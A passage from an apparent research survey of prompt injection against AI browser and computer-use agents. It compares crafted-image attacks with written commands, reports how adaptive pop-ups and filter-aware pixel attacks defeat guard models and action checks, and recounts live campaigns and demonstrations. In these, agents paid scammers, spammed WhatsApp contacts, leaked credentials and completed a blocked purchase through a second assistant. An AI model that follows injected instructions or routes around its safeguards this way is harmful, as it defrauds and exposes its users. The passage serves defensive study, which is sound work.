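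SnapGuard flagged 53% of WebInject screenshots, far more than the detectors in *WAInjectBench* did, but it may have been responding to something other than the pixel changes. Half of the ordinary screenshots have numbered boxes around buttons, which add edges to the image, and the WebInject screenshots have none. A fair test would run SnapGuard on the same pages before and after the attack.

Crafted product photos triggered an alarm 75% of the time when checked on their own, compared with 4% for ordinary photos. When the photos were part of full screenshots, the alarm rate was 13%, about the same as the 14% false alarm rate for ordinary screenshots. Any signal from one photo is apparently lost in the rest of the page. A browser could check each picture separately before drawing the page, but software that receives only the screenshot would have to find the pictures first.

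### Pop-ups that look like ordinary notices

The attacks on which WARD scored 0% make the attacker's goal explicit. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built the AdaptiveVPI benchmark around pop-ups that conceal it. Each pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, such as a check that the visitor is human, an expired session or a request to allow notifications. The harm comes from where the button leads, which the screenshot doesn't show.

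The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm into 180 pages for computer-use agents and another 180 for browser agents. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest 55-inch television on an imitation of Walmart's site. Clicking the pop-up's button starts a file download or opens the attacker's page, which prompts the agent to sign in or grant a permission. The pages run on local copies of the sites with harmless files and invented passwords.

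The researchers recorded how far each attack got:

- *Diversion:* the agent reached the attacker's page.
- *Engagement:* the agent tried to do something there, such as clicking or typing.
- *Compromise:* the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission, before any alarm.

The tests covered 11 defence setups for browser agents: two sizes of WARD, SnapGuard, three detectors from WAInjectBench, an action check, three warnings added to the agent's instructions, and a method that shows the agent examples of careful reasoning. The tests for computer-use agents covered all but one of the WAInjectBench detectors, which was left out because it needs the page's text.

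In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the pop-up using feedback from the defence, for up to ten rounds. The attack used knowledge of how the defence worked but had no access to its weights. The model could change the pop-up's title, message, button label and background, but had to keep its theme, the harm and the button's destination. Across the defences, the average compromise rate was 91.87% for computer-use agents and 91.99% for browser agents.

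Those averages are close to the rates the original pop-ups achieved with no defence, so they hide differences between the defences. The table shows compromise rates for the fixed pop-ups, then the rates after adaptation.

| Defence | Browser agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD, larger model | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
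| WAInjectBench's image classifier | 89.3% → 95.6% | 92.0% → 96.9% |
| VPI-Bench's warning to the agent | 89.4% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 99.1% |
| Examples of careful reasoning | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

WARD failed even against the fixed pop-ups, although the same test confirmed that it reduced compromise by VPI-Bench's explicit pop-ups to 0%. WARD also received the page's HTML, where a download link could reveal the danger. But its software keeps only the text and tag names, so it probably discards the address behind the button.

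Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from its smoothness check. The browser agent's screenshots had plain borders that lowered φ, and the attacker's landing pages were nearly empty. The adaptive attacker was allowed to put a picture of the website behind the form, which would raise φ without changing the attack. This probably explains much of the increase from 15.9% to 80.6%.

The main results all come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, so they don't show how often a commercial agent would fall for these pop-ups. Pages that worked on it also worked on two other open models, with average compromise rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. The success criterion is broad, because typing any text into the attacker's sign-in form counts, even if it isn't a real password. On the other hand, a determined attacker could run many more than the ten rounds of rewriting tested.

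After the researchers trained WARD's larger model on these pop-ups, compromise fell to 0% for both agents. But when they replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices that led to nothing harmful, the retrained guard raised false alarms on 38.9% of the computer-use pages and 76.7% of the browser pages. A legitimate notice and a malicious one can look the same in a screenshot, so a guard that judges only the visible page cannot reliably tell them apart.

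WARD therefore has a different blind spot for each attack, because crafted pixels contain no words to judge and the wording of the polite pop-ups doesn't sound hostile. AdaptiveVPI excluded pixel changes, so its high success rates are evidence only about the pop-ups.

### Checking the action instead of the page

An action check asks whether the agent's next step makes sense for the user's request, which could in principle catch a misled agent whatever misled it. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built such a check, called DeAction. It works in four steps:

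1. It intercepts the proposed action before the computer carries it out.
2. A language model quickly approves actions that are clearly a normal part of the task, such as opening the email program to send an email.
3. For other actions, the model looks for suspicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences and compares them with the request.
4. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction explains the problem to the agent, which proposes another action.

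The researchers tested DeAction on 2,264 actions that people had labelled, 1,000 of which did not fit the user's task. Using GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction caught 76.8% of the 1,000, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Two earlier methods using the same model caught 73.6% and 70.1%, but only 61.3% and 56.0% of their alarms were correct.

In 562 of the 1,000 cases, the agent was following a malicious instruction. The other 438 were mistakes or irrelevant steps with no attacker involved. DeAction must have caught at least 206 of these (47%), even if it caught all 562 malicious cases. It therefore doesn't rely only on finding a hostile command on the screen. That is some reason to expect it to work against crafted images too, but none of its published tests used them.

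DeAction cut the success rate of the written attacks in RedTeamCUA by more than 90%. It did worse against AdaptiveVPI, where the compromise rate under DeAction rose after adaptation from 70.4% to 74.1% for the browser agent and from 60.9% to 88.3% for the computer-use agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B, a weaker model than Ning and colleagues used, and ended each run at the first blocked action instead of letting the agent try again. DeAction might have done better with a stronger model.

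The check also blocked ordinary work. On harmless pages, half of which had a cookie banner, it raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser runs and 5 of 60 computer-use runs. Ning and colleagues had found that DeAction preserved or improved task completion on OSWorld, so the false alarms may also have come from the smaller model or the browser setting.

How well an action check works against crafted pixels should depend on what the attacker wants the agent to do. If an image makes the agent open a terminal and copy private keys while the user is shopping for a television, the action looks wrong whether pixels or words caused it. But if the image makes the agent choose a particular seller's television, the click fits the shopping task, and DeAction's quick first step would probably approve it. Seip and Hein expect existing filters and guards to miss this kind of attack for the same reason.

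The same picture can also mislead the check. DeAction's model receives the current screenshot, so if the seller's photo appears to show a stand that the television lacks, the model may detect the stand too. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that their evaluator made attacks more successful when it read the attacker's caption. Using a different vision encoder for the check should make a shared mistake less likely, but images that transfer well between encoders could fool both.

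Simple software could also block downloads and sign-ins at addresses outside an approved list. It wouldn't need to interpret the screen, because the browser can look up the address a button leads to. This would stop AdaptiveVPI's attacks at the attacker's address, regardless of the pop-up's wording, but it would do nothing against PRAC, where the whole purchase takes place on a shop the user trusts.

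### Filtering the image before the model sees it

Crafted images depend on precise pixel values, so another defense is to disturb them. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tests several filters, including random resizing and padding, rotation by up to 15 degrees, JPEG compression, cropping, and making five copies with a random 20% of the pixels blacked out.

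Some of these filters suit photographs better than screenshots. Rotating a screenshot by 15 degrees moves a button 600 pixels from the centre by about 157 pixels, so the agent's software would have to convert every click back to the original coordinates. Blacking out pixels could remove part of a digit in a price.

JPEG compression changes pixel values without moving the image's contents. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding is usually roughest for the finest patterns. If the software stores a pattern's strength in steps of 50, and an attacker raises it from 0 to 20, compression erases the change by rounding 20 back to 0.

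Image filters can weaken attacks considerably. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that turn an instruction and a screenshot into click coordinates. JPEG compression at quality 75 (on a scale where 100 keeps the most detail) and a light blur each reduced how often the attack made the model click in the wrong place, from 75.1% to below 21% on one model and from 72.9% to below 17% on another. Attempts to force a click at a chosen point succeeded less than 5% of the time. The filters also lowered ordinary click accuracy, by up to 5 points on the first model and less than 1 point on the second.

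In those tests the attacker had not planned for a filter. An attacker who expects one can include it in the search:

minimize over δ: *L*( *M*(*F*(*I* + δ), *t*), *y*\* )

Here *F* is the filter, and the other symbols are the same as in the original attack. Rounding gives no useful gradient, so attackers typically replace it with a smooth approximation, much as Wang and colleagues did for the monitor's colour conversion. The search can then favour coarser patterns that survive compression.

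Seip and Hein tested JPEG compression against attacks on shopping agents. At quality 75, the agent chose the attacker's product 22.6% of the time, about the rate expected from a random choice among five products. When they included the compression in the search for adversarial pixels, the rate rose to 41.3%. That is well below PRAC's average of 83.7% on unfiltered screenshots, but it would still roughly double the seller's chance of a sale.

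*DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that control robots. Compression at quality 50 held the attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 28.7% when the attacker planned for compression. Milder compression, at quality 75 or above, left the original attack largely effective on two of the four sets of robot tasks. The attack changes a patch in the camera's view, so these figures are only a rough guide to attacks on screens.

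Filters still gave some protection in both adaptive results, but these results may overstate how much. Attackers could recover more of their lost success with a longer search, a better approximation of the filter or a larger pixel budget. Choosing a filter at random for each screenshot would make attacks harder to plan, although attackers can average over likely filters just as they average over page layouts.

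Filters offer much less protection against readable commands. Large, clear print survives JPEG compression, and shrinking an image can reveal a message that an attacker has hidden so that it appears at the smaller size. A blur strong enough to make a printed command illegible would also hide prices in type of the same size, and Seip and Hein warn that filtering may make it harder for the agent to read text.

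## Which attack deployed agents are more likely to meet

An agent working on the open web today is much more likely to meet a written command than a crafted image. Security companies have found commands on live websites aimed at AI agents, while a limited search found no report of anyone using a crafted image against an agent outside research. But an attacker who knows which open model an agent runs on may do better with an image.

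### What the attacker needs

| | Crafted image | Command shown on the screen | Command hidden in the page's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The weights of the agent's model or a close relative | None | None |
| Control of the page | One picture, in the least demanding attacks | Anything a user may post, such as a comment or photo | Usually the attacker's own website |
| Queries to the target | None, with the weights | None for a fixed command, hundreds for a searched one | None for a fixed command |
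| Computing | Graphics cards and hundreds to thousands of search steps | Very little | Very little |
| Can people see it? | Barely, if the pixel changes are small | Yes | Only in the page's source |
| Agents it can reach | Those that see the screen and run on the attacked model | Those that see the screen | Those that read the code |

The weights are the hardest thing for the attacker to get, and the other requirements are modest. Han and colleagues ran their experiments on four workstation graphics cards, and their searches took between 245 and 750 rounds on average, depending on the agent.

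An attack image takes more steps to craft when it has to work on several models. Aichberger and colleagues needed about 74,000 steps for a desktop patch that worked on three related Llama models, compared with about 20,000 for one model. The patch still did not transfer effectively to a fourth Llama model that they had left out of the search.

A written command takes almost no computing to make, but an attacker who puts it on their own website has to attract agents to the site. A marketplace seller's listing already gets visitors. But if shoppers notice a command printed in the seller's photo, they may report it, and the marketplace may remove the listing. The seller usually can't edit the marketplace's code to hide the command there, so a crafted photo has an advantage here.

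### The argument over practicality

*WARD*, which presents a guard model, calls pixel attacks such as WebInject "less practical" for the reasons given in the previous section. It adds that written attacks occur naturally as web content and that attackers can deploy them at scale.

Han et al. and Aichberger et al. argue the opposite. Their main arguments are that attackers can study open models in full, that a single picture posted on someone else's site can be enough to hijack an agent, and that the user sees nothing suspicious.

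An attacker can target an agent that runs on an open model without having the exact version of that model. When Han and colleagues tried WebMirage images on related models, such as a newer version or one built from the same parts, the images worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time. Across unrelated open models, the rate fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%.

These results cover agents that choose from a numbered or labelled list of page elements. Han and colleagues did not test agents that click on screen coordinates, which is how Anthropic's computer-use tool works. They also used older open models, so the results are weak evidence about the commercial agents most people can buy.

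WebMirage's single picture works across many page arrangements and still works when users word their requests differently. When the researchers reworded each request in 30 ways, the average success rate fell only from 94.1% to 89.8%. The attacker still has to know roughly how the site lays out its listings.

Picture size had a larger effect. In a controlled test with four equally sized pictures, WebMirage succeeded 62.8% of the time when the attacker's picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. The television photo in the running example fills about 8%, but many shop thumbnails are smaller.

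Han and colleagues never uploaded their product images to a shop, which might have compressed or resized them. When they applied JPEG compression at quality 75, the attack's success rate fell from 91.9% to 75.2%.

Defences built for other attacks barely affected WebMirage. Its success rate was 91.9% with no defence, 91.9% with WebGuard, which rates the risk of each proposed action, and 86.5% with WebSentinel, which looks for injected text. The image also rarely drew attention by misfiring. Agents selected the attacker's listing at only 1.8% to 3.0% of the decision points where it was visible but irrelevant to the request.

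But if an agent reads the page's code, written commands can also be hidden from people. A crafted image's stealth matters most when the agent relies on the screen alone and people also look at the page.

Han and colleagues also tested a written command in the HTML text of the attacker's listing, and agents obeyed it only 4.8% to 9.6% of the time. The comparison seems to favour images, but it is uneven because the researchers optimized each image against the model for hundreds of rounds and used one fixed template for the text. That template opened with an alarm and told the agent to ignore the user's request. Earlier tests showed that commands work better when they resemble part of the user's task, and that searching for better wording can help a great deal.

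Aichberger and colleagues also argue that if computer-use agents become as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that succeeds once in a million times would still compromise hundreds of systems. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to text. A written command that reached the same users and worked ten times as often would compromise thousands.

### Written commands on live websites

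Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found on real websites. Mascellino (2026) covered them on 6 July in a news article with the same title.

In the first campaign, the attackers built a page imitating the documentation for a Python code library and filled it with search terms to make it rank highly. An agent looking for help with the library would find instructions to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The attackers put these instructions in metadata meant for search engines and in text positioned far off the screen. An agent working only from screenshots would not have seen them, but the page also displayed the payment options openly to catch human developers.

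Zscaler built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it against the site with 26 language models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and no real money, so the test shows which models would follow the instructions under permissive conditions.

There is no confirmed case of an agent paying the scammers. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler's director of security research told SC Media that the low price may be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agents' spending limits.

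The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site used styling code to hide instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one. When Zscaler gave models the page's content, GPT-5.4 accepted the site in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. No model accepted it when the real DeBank site was available for comparison.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected a broader range of cases. In one, a scam advert for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI moderator approve it. Other attacks told agents to send money, delete databases or buy running shoes. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list, so the two companies' findings partly overlap.

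Many of the commands were jokes or protests against automated scraping. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output, and one page contained a command to write the word "cabbage" five million times. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%.

Of the commands Unit 42 found, 37.8% were in plain visible text, often in a page footer that few people read. A screenshot agent could read these if it scrolled far enough. About half used techniques that leave nothing legible on screen, such as zero-size text, text in the background colour or text in HTML attributes. Much of what attackers are trying today would therefore reach browser agents that read HTML but not agents that only see the screen.

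The scam advert also came closest to an image attack. One of its many techniques used code to draw hidden words on a canvas, an area of the page that holds pixels instead of text. Some automated readers can recover such words with text recognition. But the words were in ordinary letters, and the attack didn't use any model's gradients.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advert checker in real use. The websites show what attackers are trying, but not how often the attacks succeed.

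### Demonstrations on commercial browser agents

Researchers have also shown that text can mislead agents people actually use. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden instructions on the linked page told the agent to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact.

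Atlas complied, and the message invited each contact to sign up for the same newsletter. Aichberger and colleagues had warned that a crafted image could spread similarly by making agents like or share the post containing it. Zenity achieved much the same effect with text. The instructions were hidden from the user, but Gulf News doesn't specify whether they appeared anywhere in the screenshot or only in the page's code.

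In another test, Zenity got Atlas to add a delivery address and put a tablet in an Amazon basket. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did.

Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections and extended them to browsing in the ChatGPT app. The company had already planned to close Atlas on 9 August, so the exact demonstration may no longer work on any current product.

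LayerX, another security company, tested six AI browsers and browser extensions, including Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two making five. After an agent had given such answers, the page told it to follow a link and copy a text box. The link led to the user's work repository on GitHub, and all six agents copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

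The demonstration used a harmless test file. The puzzle was part of the page's content, but Mascellino doesn't say whether the agents read it from the screen or from the HTML. LayerX said that OpenAI had fixed the problem and that Anthropic's attempted fix had failed.

In Zenity's and LayerX's tests, the attackers needed a web page and some persuasive text. The tests show that commercial agents are vulnerable, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary browsing, because the researchers chose the tasks and led the agents to the pages. Gulf News reports that few people have adopted AI browsers so far, partly because the agents are slow. This limits how many agents meet either kind of attack.

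### What the absence of crafted images shows

The lack of known crafted-image attacks is only modest evidence that attackers don't use them, because the tools that find attacks mostly search for written instructions. In the *WAInjectBench* tests, even detectors that examined screenshots flagged WebInject pages less often than ordinary pages.

Suppose, for illustration, that existing scanners would catch one crafted image in every 100. If attackers had put 100 such images on the web, the chance that nobody had caught any would be

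0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A few crafted images could therefore be circulating unnoticed, but a large and profitable campaign would probably leave other traces, such as complaints about purchases or missing money.

Laboratories' own tests could help settle how well commercial agents resist optimized images, but a limited search found no system card (the safety report published with a model) that reports testing a computer-use agent against them. Unless a laboratory says that its injection tests included such images, a low attack success rate should be read as evidence about written commands only.

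### When a crafted image would pay better

An attacker who has to choose between the two attacks can compare their expected success. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose a crafted image works 90% of the time on agents that run on one open model and never on any others, while a written command works 20% of the time on every agent. If *s* is the share of visiting agents that run on the open model, the image succeeds on 0.9 × *s* of visits and the text on 0.2. The image is better when

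*s* > 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 22%

If 100 of 1,000 visiting agents ran the open model, the image would succeed against 90 agents and the text against 200. If 300 ran it, the image would succeed against 270, compared with 200 for the text.

If the image also works sometimes on other models, the condition becomes

*s* > (*t* − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)

*p* is the image's success rate on the model it was crafted for, *q* is its success rate on other models, and *t* is the text's success rate. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

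| Change | *p* | *q* | *t* | Share needed for the image to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90% | 0% | 20% | 22% |
| The image is small and the shop compresses it | 50% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| The image transfers a little | 90% | 10% | 20% | 12.5% |
| The image transfers as often as the text works | 90% | 20% | 20% | Any share above zero |
| Half of the agents never read the text | 90% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
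| Training makes models resist text | 90% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| The attacker searches for better wording | 90% | 0% | 50% | 56% |

Han and colleagues' results suggest values close to those in the second row. A picture filling 2% of the screen worked 62.8% of the time, and the attack kept about 82% of its success rate after compression. If the two effects multiply, a compressed picture of that size would work about 51% of the time.

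Better transfer would make the image attack much more competitive. Han and colleagues' four tests on unrelated open models averaged about 15% success. With *q* at that level and *p* still at 90%, the break-even share would be about 7%. But Seip and Hein's images barely worked on closed models, which many people's agents use, so 15% is probably too high for *q* across all visiting agents.

If most developers trained their models to resist text commands, attackers would also have a stronger reason to try crafted pixels, even if only a few agents ran on a model they could inspect. One such method, SecPO, cut the success of commands found by search and shown in pictures to 0% on one open model. The 2% in the table assumes that this training would leave the image's 90% success rate unchanged, which nobody has tested. If the training halved that rate, the required share would be about 4%.

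Text doesn't work equally well on every model either. In Zscaler's payment test, for instance, it worked on four models and failed on 22. Open models may be easier to mislead with text, as they were in the Repeat-After-Me tests. Suppose text works 80% of the time on the open model and 10% elsewhere. The image would then win only if

0.9 × *s* > 0.8 × *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)

which requires *s* to be above 50%. An image gains the most on an open model that resists text but not pixels. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, one of the models that Aichberger and colleagues' joint patch controlled, was also one of the four that paid in Zscaler's test. An attacker targeting agents on that model might not need an image at all.

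How long the attack stays online also matters. If a shop removed a printed command after 100 agent visits but left an unnoticed photo up for 1,000, the photo would get ten times as many chances, and the required share would fall from 22% to about 2%. The photo loses this advantage on a website the attacker owns, because nobody else can remove the text.

The extra cost of making an image matters less than the share of agents running the attacked model. If the image costs $500 more than the text and each success earns $3, the price of the fake licence key, the attacker would need 167 additional successes to recover the cost. With 30% of agents on the attacked model, the image succeeds 7 percentage points more often than the text, so the attacker would recover the cost after about 2,400 agent visits. With 10% on that model, the text would succeed more often, so the image would never recover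 its extra cost.

These calculations apply to an attacker who doesn't choose which agents to target. The shares are unknown. Aichberger and colleagues say that open models are commonly used to build computer-use agents, but they don't estimate how many agents run on each model.

An attacker who targets a single organization doesn't need that estimate. If a company's purchasing agent runs on a known open model, *s* is 100% for that target, and the image in the example works 90% of the time, compared with 20% for text. A supplier who wants its products chosen could post such a photo, and the company's staff would have no suspicious sentence to notice.
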